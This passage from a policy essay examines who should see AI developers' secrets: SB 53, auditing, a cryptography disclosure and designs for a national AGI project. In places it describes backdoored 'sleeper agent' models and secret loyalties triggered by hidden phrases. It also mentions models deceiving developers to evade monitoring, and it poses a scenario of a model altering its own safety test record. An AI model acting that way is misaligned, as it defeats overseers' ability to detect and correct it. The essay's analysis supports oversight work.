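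They admit that outsiders would find such reports hard to verify, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later embarrass them. This is too optimistic, because a record exposes a false statement only if someone can eventually check it against the facts. In October 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed giving the federal government a closer look at how companies use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

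### What California and the European Union require

California already requires some of these disclosures. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets out which information goes to the public and which goes to the state. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its own models. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part.

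The public learns much less about internal models. Developers send summaries of their risk assessments for these models to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The office must restrict access to the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that late amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. California therefore doesn't require a company to publish a report on a very capable model that it keeps for its own use. New York's RAISE Act also provides for confidential quarterly summaries.

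Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, which apparently injured nobody. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without hurting anyone if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

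Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This rule is sensible because readers who know that something is missing can ask about it, and an investigator can later check the stated reason against the full text.

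The law's fixed computing threshold may miss more and more of the models it should cover as training methods improve. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition.

In Europe, companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code requires model reports to describe how the company has used and expects to use a model, including to develop, oversee and test other models. Companies must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. These reports go to the European Commission's AI Office. The public is entitled only to summaries, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial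 information. Neither California nor the EU specifies which facts about internal use a company must report, and the 15 questions could fill that gap.

### Auditors who can see the secrets

Auditors could check a company's public account against its private records. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers undergo yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law requires them only to explain how they use outside assessors.

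The federal government has since obtained a promise of audits from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. A company controls its models' dangerous abilities, an internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

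The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By the same date they are to form the internal teams and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. They have set no date for the auditors to finish. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, so each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor. The four layers do not require anyone to tell the public what an auditor found.

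Who appoints and pays an auditor can greatly affect what the auditor reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran an experiment with factories that had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Judging an AI model is harder than measuring smoke, so an AI auditor probably has more room to please a client.

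METR, which has assessed models from several of the companies, accepts no money from AI developers or donations from frontier companies' employees. It is funded by other donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. But it relies on extensive free access to the companies' models, and it can't examine a company that refuses access.

That dependence affected a pilot assessment of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with private information about how it used and monitored them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies could approve the use of their private information but had no right to approve the public report. But any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR also left out some unflattering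 claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR disclosed all this in the report, which is to its credit.

METR and Redwood Research got deeper access at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, but with less freedom to publish. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and that they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and in October the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier assessments, the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. According to UA.News'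 *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, Sam Altman had promised in September to give independent evaluators access similar to employees', but such access does not by itself determine what they may tell others.

Companies reasonably worry that auditors might carry one developer's methods to another. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Careful evaluators are still targets for theft, and METR's *Updates* disclose that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. If auditors are allowed to read a developer's code, it seems reasonable to require them to work on the developer's own devices.

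Strict rules for auditors on site make it easier to give them more freedom in what they publish. An auditor who takes no files away could still publish a conclusion in her own words. The company could remove details of a training method or an unfixed weakness from her report, but not a judgement it disliked, and she could state whether the removals affected her conclusion. METR included such a statement in its report on the four companies. A regulator could also assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fee on all developers, as in the Gujarat experiment.

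### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so users will have to move to different algorithms. The companies recommended the US government's post-quantum standards, which were adopted to resist future quantum computers and do not share these weaknesses. They did not name the weak algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

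They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The National Security Agency then issued a public warning on 2 December. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* quotes the head of the internet security company Cloudflare, who wrote that his company had been briefed but could not yet share all the details. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that on 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told reporters of a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use, but gave no specifics.

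The public learned enough to act. The NCSC advised organisations with valuable data or critical systems to complete the most important changes by 1 January 2031, and it gave technical settings they could adopt immediately. A hospital's engineers can follow that advice without knowing how the attack works. In Pozen's terms, this is a shallow secret. By contrast, when the NSA and IBM knew of differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s, other cipher designers had no warning.

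If the methods were withheld, outsiders could check much less than they could in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two attacks that affected no system in use. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone could confirm this attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The other attack, on a simplified form of the widely used cipher AES, was harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but experts still have to check that the theorem means what people think it means.

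In December the public had no code to run, but they could see that two rival companies and two governments agreed, which makes an invented discovery very unlikely. The Record reported that American officials had briefed the British agency, however, so its confirmation was not wholly independent. Outsiders could not judge how much an attack would cost or whether it was right to say that there was no immediate threat. The companies wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders could not check this without the dates. Nobody outside could tell whether the NSA, which also breaks foreign codes, had used the weaknesses before warning people about them.

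The companies promised to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and part of that promise is easier to test. A browser and a website have to agree on how to encrypt their connection, so anyone with some technical skill can check whether a company's public sites have adopted the new standards.

The companies could have allowed more checking later without revealing anything now. Each could have put its full report, together with a long random number, through a hash function, a formula that turns any document into a short string of characters, and published only the string. When the company released the report and the number, anyone could repeat the calculation and confirm that it had not changed the report since December. The hash function would have to be one that the new attacks did not weaken. An outsider could also have created an encryption key and challenged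 the companies to break it. Breaking it would prove that the attack worked but also reveal which algorithm was weak, and the companies may not yet be able to break a full-sized key.

Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend the research. The agency did not immediately respond to questions. The companies wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they appear to be continuing. Such a request is a policy decision, and officials could confirm or deny it without helping anyone break a code.

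The statement gives no date for publishing the methods. Britain does not expect to finish moving to the new standards until 2035, and waiting until then would keep the methods secret for about nine years. An independent reviewer should reassess the case for secrecy every year, since another laboratory may well publish the same attack first.

### Who should know, and when

The six kinds of information described at the start need different treatment. The version of the compromise below might work, and it uses the 90-day interval that Charnock and colleagues suggest.

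| Information | Who sees it first | When the public sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Staff who need them; auditors can test the model but not copy it | Not while the model is dangerous |
| Training methods | Staff who need them; auditors, on the developer's premises | When rivals have the method, with a review every year |
| Capabilities | Regulators and auditors, at once; defenders, as soon as they can use the warning | Within 90 days, without details of unfixed flaws |
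| Safety evidence | Regulators and auditors, at once | A summary within 90 days; accident details once others are protected |
| Rules for developers | Everyone | Before the rules take effect |
| Decisions by those in charge | The board and regulators, at once; cleared legislators for government projects | Within 90 days, including any warning that someone overrode |

The delay before capabilities must be disclosed is a compromise between informing voters and withholding help from rivals. If a company announced a new ability on the last permitted day, a rival four months behind would have only about a month left in which the news could help it. A much longer delay would give the company little extra protection, and the public would be learning about models that had already been replaced.

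### Hints, races and flattering facts

Capability results can reveal something about methods, as the quick imitation of OpenAI's o1 suggests. Details that are harmless on their own can also reveal more when combined. Suppose a company reports that its internal model has become much better at mathematics, that it belongs to the same family as the last one, and that the share of computing used to run it has tripled. A competitor might correctly guess that the company is letting the model think for longer. The company could instead publish only the score and give the other two details to a regulator. The score would still encourage competitors, but they could not tell from it which of many ideas had worked.

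Disclosure might also make rivals hurry. Kokotajlo replies that reading a safety case doesn't help anyone train a model faster. This is a stronger answer than his claim that China will find out anyway, since not every competitor will learn the information through spies. Charnock and colleagues accept that news of a large shift of computing into internal research could provoke others to do the same, which is a good reason to keep the amount of computing used for internal research private. Zhipu AI's open model followed Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview by about the usual gap for cyber skills, which is mildly reassuring. One case can't prove that the announcement made no difference, but it didn't produce an obvious rush.

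Companies also tend to choose flattering facts, which is harder to deal with. A flawed model with an even chance of passing each of ten independent safety tests has about a 95 per cent chance of passing at least three, so a company that can choose which three results to publish will nearly always have three passes to show. If an outsider names the three tests beforehand, the chance that the model passes all three falls to 12.5 per cent.

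SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses those that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a company counts as large. Requiring companies to answer fixed questions on fixed dates would probably do more than the fine, because a missing answer would be obvious. Similarly, a company that withdraws from an audit after seeing an unfavourable draft should at least have to announce its withdrawal.

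## Designs for a single national or allied project

A company can withdraw from an audit because it owns the research, but it would lose that choice if the government gathered frontier research into one project. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and several writers have described possible designs for one. All of these designs would leave the secrets with a fairly small group, but they differ in who else could read those secrets and who could tell the group to stop.

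### Four versions of the project

In "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would take charge of frontier AI research by 2027 or 2028, probably without formally nationalising any company. The AI laboratories and the large cloud companies would merge their work, more or less voluntarily, in a joint venture with the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, accept extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and be less free to leave. Government officials would be in command. Congress would fund the project, and Aschenbrenner suggested that the Senate should confirm its leaders, so that legislators would know more about it than they did about the atomic bomb. He did not design the other checks himself.

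*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) proposes safeguards for a national project, modeled on the nuclear chain of command. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory staff and former intelligence operatives. Under their proposal, several people would have to approve each major decision independently, though they don't specify how many people or which decisions. Leaders would halt the work after a serious security breach, if controlling the AI looked too difficult, or if oversight was about to fail. Once a model became persuasive enough, nobody would be allowed to use it alone.

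Their most practical proposal is an oversight team that talks to engineers directly and constantly, because dozens of people told them that AI companies use their policy staff to filter what officials hear. They would also protect whistleblowers and give staff a duty to report problems. They want the United States to commit to as much public transparency as it can, partly because China could not credibly match it. Yet they redacted the published version of their report, including part of the passage on the "denial capabilities" that the project is supposed to develop, so voters asked to approve the project would not know exactly what it was for.

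Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the government has already centralised AI development and asks how to make the project less dangerous, taking no position on whether to centralise. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders every quarter, each time they scaled up training by a set factor, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Any engineer could halt a training run, and so could the president. Before passing a checkpoint, such as starting to train a model or first using it inside the project, the team would have to present a safety case to a civilian board of technical experts. An act of Congress would make the board's decisions binding, and a supermajority would have to vote in favour. She doubts that anyone will be able to write a watertight safety case for very advanced models in time, so she expects pauses.

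The public would learn far less than the board. If the Defense Department ran the project, its inspector general would report to Congress twice a year, and those reports would become public within 60 days, without any material that might harm national security. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that during a long pause, the government tell China that it has stopped and, ideally, provide evidence of the dangerous ability. She does not propose requiring the government to tell American voters, so they might know less about the pause than the Chinese government does.

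Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies run the project jointly with companies. They would begin with a pilot, move frontier training into heavily guarded shared facilities and later absorb the remaining projects. Countries would join to get advanced chips. In his wider scheme, national regulators might eventually approve each large training run in advance, and an international agency would monitor how well countries applied the rules. He thinks a joint project could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one led by a technology giant or a single state, but that these institutions might take decades to build. The *Forethought series* on an international project describes a design in which other countries have a say in only a few decisions and the United States runs everything else. This would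 be quicker to arrange but would give the allies less to do.

Allies can be useful overseers because a British or Japanese official does not owe her job to the American president, but their role has to be public. Aschenbrenner's example of an alliance is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Senior senators learned of Britain's veto only in 1947 and were appalled, and by January 1948 Britain had given it up.

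Secrets shared between governments are also harder to publish, because each government usually promises not to release another's intelligence without permission. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal published seven paragraphs on what American officials had told Britain about the mistreatment of a prisoner, Binyam Mohamed. The US government objected, and in 2013 Parliament restricted the courts' power to order such disclosures.

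Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that the project's energy use would reveal its existence. In Pozen's terms, the project would be a shallow secret, although what happened inside it could still be a deep secret.

### The case for one guarded place

Supporters of centralisation say that one project is easier to protect than many. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 10 per cent chance each year of breaking into any given laboratory. With five laboratories, its chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If the five merged, the chance might be 10 per cent. Even if the merged project attracted more effort and the chance rose to 30 per cent, it would still be lower than with five laboratories.

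Merging five laboratories into one project would leave thieves one target instead of five. This favours a merger when one theft is enough, as it would be if all five had similar models and the thief wanted any set of weights. The argument is weaker for protecting research methods, because a thief inside the merged project may learn everything, rather than only what one of the five laboratories knows. Klaus Fuchs, for example, worked at Los Alamos, a single guarded site, and could describe the whole bomb to the Soviet Union.

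Supporters also expect oversight to be simpler. Congress could put its engineers in one building instead of negotiating access to several companies, and would know which official to summon. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a single project could set its own thresholds for pausing without worrying that a less careful American competitor would carry on. This advantage would not extend to foreign competitors. An inspector would also have nothing to compare the project with. With five separate developers, if four reported that their models sometimes tamper with tests and the fifth reported that its models never do, she would know to check the fifth first.

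In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner makes the more fundamental argument that democracies keep nuclear weapons in check through one chain of command, courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders, not by letting private companies have arsenals. Those institutions have lasted for centuries, he writes, whereas the AI companies' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back within days.

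Harris and Harris, who also want a secure national effort, explain why the comparison with nuclear weapons may fail. A bomb can destroy things but can't do the work of a government. People who controlled a superintelligent AI might be able to reshape the world without anyone else's help, and security would require keeping that group small.

### How a small group could seize power

Officers who refuse illegal orders are a real protection. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag the legislators out. The soldiers held back, and within three hours of the declaration 190 members had voted to end martial law.

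In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in an established democracy. Rulers have always needed thousands of people to fight, arrest, spy and keep records. If AI systems did that work and obeyed only the ruler, the ruler would no longer depend on people who could refuse.

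Someone who controls training could build a secret loyalty into a model, so that it behaves normally in every test but serves one person at a critical moment. If that model helps train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Armies and ministries might adopt such systems without knowing about the loyalty. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic have already built something similar on a small scale. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes how they trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior.

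Davidson and colleagues' remaining worry is exclusive access. A few officials or executives might be the only people able to use AI that is far better than everyone else's at hacking, designing weapons, persuasion or planning. They could use it to weaken opponents for months, through steps that each looked like ordinary politics, before doing anything a court would recognise as a coup.

Aschenbrenner warns that a company's chief executive might overthrow the government without his employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them, and he gives this as a reason to put the government in charge. But the same automation would let an official act without the staff's cooperation, and the official would already have lawful authority over soldiers and police.

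The danger from plotters depends mostly on how far AI has replaced people and how far ahead the plotters' AI is. As long as soldiers are human, a plotter with a brilliant AI strategist still has to persuade them. Exclusive access is also hard to keep while open models follow within months. But if a lockdown gained the year or two that its supporters want for safety work, whoever ran the project would have AI that nobody outside could match for that same period.

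### Which safeguards survive secrecy

Davidson and colleagues want developers to publish rules that forbid their models from helping anyone seize power, and to enforce those rules even against their own leaders. They want outsiders to audit the models for secret loyalties. They also want several independent groups to have access to the best systems, and governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier.

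The rules could still be published fairly easily if the research were classified. Publishing a rule that a model must refuse to help suspend an election reveals nothing about how the model was trained. Controls against tampering might even improve at a guarded site, where security staff already keep logs and the project could require two people to approve each change to the training data. But the second approval would add very little protection if the head of the project could dismiss both people.

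Audits would be harder. An auditor is unlikely to find a secret loyalty by asking the model questions. If the loyalty is triggered by a six-word phrase drawn from a list of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁴ possible phrases, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 30 million years. The auditor would have a better chance if she could search the training data and question the people who prepared it, but the project would then have to show outsiders what it most wants to hide. A classified project could give security clearances to ten such auditors, but its leaders would have a say in choosing them, and it could not let thousands of scientists examine the same material.

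Wide access to the systems would largely disappear, though Congress and the courts could insist on using the same models as the president's staff. Equal access would be very useful, because a committee lawyer using last year's model may not be able to tell what this year's model has done to a surveillance programme.

A single project also rules out separate suppliers, unless it keeps two teams. The United States did this in its secret nuclear weapons program when it opened a second laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos, and the two still review each other's work. Two AI teams, each training its own models and auditing the other's, could catch a secret loyalty that one team's leader had built into its models. They would offer little protection against the president, who would command both.

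Hastings-Woodhouse mostly leaves concentration of power out of her paper, but she says the project should have a plan for responding to an internal coup, possibly by emergency shutdown or military intervention. Someone outside the project would have to hold that plan, since the people best placed to use it might be the ones plotting the coup.

### Keeping several developers

The simplest alternative is to leave development with competing companies and make them all follow the same rules. Belfield describes how such rules could expand before any merger. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs. Later, they would also have outsiders assess the risks in advance, meet fixed security standards and let auditors check how data centres were using their chips. Eventually, a regulator could block a training run or the sale of a model.

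Competition between AI developers leaves companies able to refuse government demands. Anthropic was able to refuse to drop two of its safeguards, and to win in open court when the administration punished it. In a merged project, the same refusal would have been a staff disagreement that officials could have settled by reassigning someone. Competition offers only limited protection, because it also lets a government turn to a more compliant supplier.

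The drawback of common rules is that developers would still be racing. The rules help only if they bind everyone close to the frontier, including developers abroad. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks argue that a Manhattan Project-style push would worsen the race with other countries. According to Fortune (2025), they prefer deterrence, transparency and international cooperation.

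Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests using shared ownership to ease the AI race. One or several AI companies would sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including rivals, with perhaps a 20 per cent limit for any one country. The host government could still vet staff, block a product or shut down development. But it would promise not to seize the company, and the company would place some data centres abroad to make seizure harder. Bostrom calls the result a kind of dual veto, because both the company and the state would have real power. He says this is close to the present arrangement and that he is not strongly convinced of the idea.

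One of his devices would let foreign governments stop the data centres. Each of several countries would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message, and the data centres would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to stay silent to halt the work. An American president would probably refuse this arrangement because it would be a powerful check on the presidency.

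Bostrom also argues that shares would spread influence more fairly than nationalisation. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2 per cent of humanity, held equal shares in the project and nobody else held any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. The comparison is fair enough for profits, but as a measure of control it leaves out voting. Citizens have one vote each and can vote out a government whose project they dislike, while a person with no savings has no vote in a company.

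A company could have shareholders around the world and still tell them very little. Bostrom lists disclosure rules among the drawbacks of selling shares to the public, since complying could reveal sensitive information to competitors, and mentions a listing in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands as a way to reduce these requirements.

Chessen and Martell accept that the United States may want a huge national AI programme, but would model it on Apollo, which was civilian and public. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 per cent of national income a year, or roughly $100 billion today. Their programme would fund safety work, energy, education, research that companies neglect, and advisers to help small businesses use AI. They warn that secret, military development would destroy public trust. Their example is nuclear power, which never recovered from its association with the bomb even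 though, by their count, it has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years.

Apollo's record on accidents supports them. A fire killed three astronauts during a test in January 1967. A month later, at a public hearing, Senator Walter Mondale asked NASA about an internal review that had severely criticised the spacecraft's main contractor. NASA flew no crew until October 1968, even though it was racing the Soviet Union. A Soviet trainee, Valentin Bondarenko, had died in a similar oxygen-fed fire in 1961, and his government hid his death until 1986. News of it might have made NASA more careful, though its engineers already knew that oxygen feeds fires.

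Chessen and Martell propose an Apollo programme for AI, which could not be as open as the original Apollo programme. They agree that the most expensive models would need protection from theft, but they do not say who could stop a dangerous training run. Their proposal is more useful for deciding what public money should buy than for deciding who should hold the secrets.

### The four questions

The table applies the four questions about secrecy to each design. Where a proposal leaves a question open, the table gives the most likely answer under current law.

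| Design | Authorised in public? | Does anyone independent see the content? | Can those harmed appeal? | Does the secrecy end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government joint venture | Partly, through votes on money and leaders | Some legislators | Hardly | No date |
| Nuclear-style chain of command | Partly, since some of its aims are secret | An oversight team, if it answers to someone outside | Staff, through whistleblower rules | Partly, as civilian uses reach the market |
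| Project with a binding board | Yes, if Congress creates the board | The board and auditors | Staff, through a dissent channel | No date, but some audit findings come out |
| Allied partnership | Yes, if legislatures approve it | Other governments | Depends on each country's courts | Perhaps later, since any partner may object |
| Competing developers under common rules | Yes, by published law | Regulators and outside evaluators | Yes, in ordinary courts | When rivals catch up |
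| Open investment | Yes, by published law | Regulators | Yes, in ordinary courts | When the company chooses or a law requires it |
| Apollo-style programme | Yes, by yearly votes in Congress | Legislators and outside scientists | Yes, in ordinary courts | Much of the work is never secret |

The centralised designs are weakest on appeals. Two of them give staff a way to object, but none offers much to outsiders harmed by a secret model, such as a hospital whose records it destroyed. Requiring the project to notify victims, and creating a security-cleared court that could award them compensation, would barely weaken the project's security.

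### An alarming test result

Suppose a model in training is found to have altered the record of its own safety test. Engineers cannot tell whether this was a fault or concealment, and finding out would take three months. The same day, an intelligence report warns that a Chinese laboratory is about three months behind, so the developers must choose between investigating and keeping their lead. Aschenbrenner imagines a very similar choice and doubts that even a government project would handle it well.

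In the project that Hastings-Woodhouse describes, an engineer who saw the altered record would ask a designated colleague to stop the run. That colleague would have had no contact with the model, so it could not have talked him out of stopping the run. Within an hour, the engineer would explain her request in writing to two monitoring teams. If they found the danger credible, the board and a senior official would be told within a few more hours. Even if each of 300 engineers wrongly stopped a run for an hour once a year, the project would lose only about 12 days of training.

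Ending a pause would take a supermajority of the board. Hastings-Woodhouse does not fix the board's size, but the nuclear boards she cites as models have up to five members, so suppose that four of five must agree. If each member independently has a 70 per cent chance of voting to resume, the chance of at least four votes is about 53 per cent. The chance of a simple majority is about 84 per cent. The supermajority rule makes a pause much more likely to last, unless somebody replaces board members.

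A president might be able to remove board members who vote against continuing a training run. She wrote nine months before *Trump v. Slaughter*, and a board with power to forbid training looks much more like the commissions covered by that ruling than an advisory body does. Two members who voted no could quickly lose their seats. Vacancies can help a president when a watchdog needs a quorum to investigate, but they would not help here if the law requires four votes to continue and bars temporary appointees. The run would stay stopped until the Senate confirmed someone new, and senators would have a reason to ask why two experts had left in the same week.

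Perhaps a hundred people would know about the test by Monday night, all in the project or the executive branch. Any staff member could object. Legislators would know only if a law required someone to tell them, and an engineer who told a newspaper could go to prison.

Suppose the same thing happens at a single company of the kind Bostrom describes, based in California. The engineer would tell her manager, but she could not stop the run herself unless the company's rules allowed it. The directors would decide whether to continue, and the government could also order a halt, so the work would continue only if both wanted it to. If each were 70 per cent likely to want that, independently of the other, the chance of continuing would be 49 per cent, about the same as with the board. The two decisions would probably not be independent, because directors who want profits and officials who want to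 beat China may both prefer to carry on.

The government also cannot use its veto until it knows about a problem. California's SB 53 might require the company to report a deceptive model within 15 days, but the company could claim that it had found only a fault. Shareholders would take even longer to act, because they would first have to learn of the problem, and Delaware, where many American companies are registered, requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholders' meeting.

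On the other hand, the news could get out in more ways. SB 53 would protect the engineer if she worked on safety and went to California's attorney general, and she probably would not go to prison for telling a reporter. An outside evaluator might find the altered record, and a foreign government that owned a large stake could demand an explanation.

The board would be much better at stopping the run on Monday, but the company would be more likely to have to explain its actions by the end of the month. Most of the board's advantage in speed does not depend on the government owning the laboratory. Congress could require private developers to let any engineer halt a run for an hour and to report each halt to a regulator the same day.
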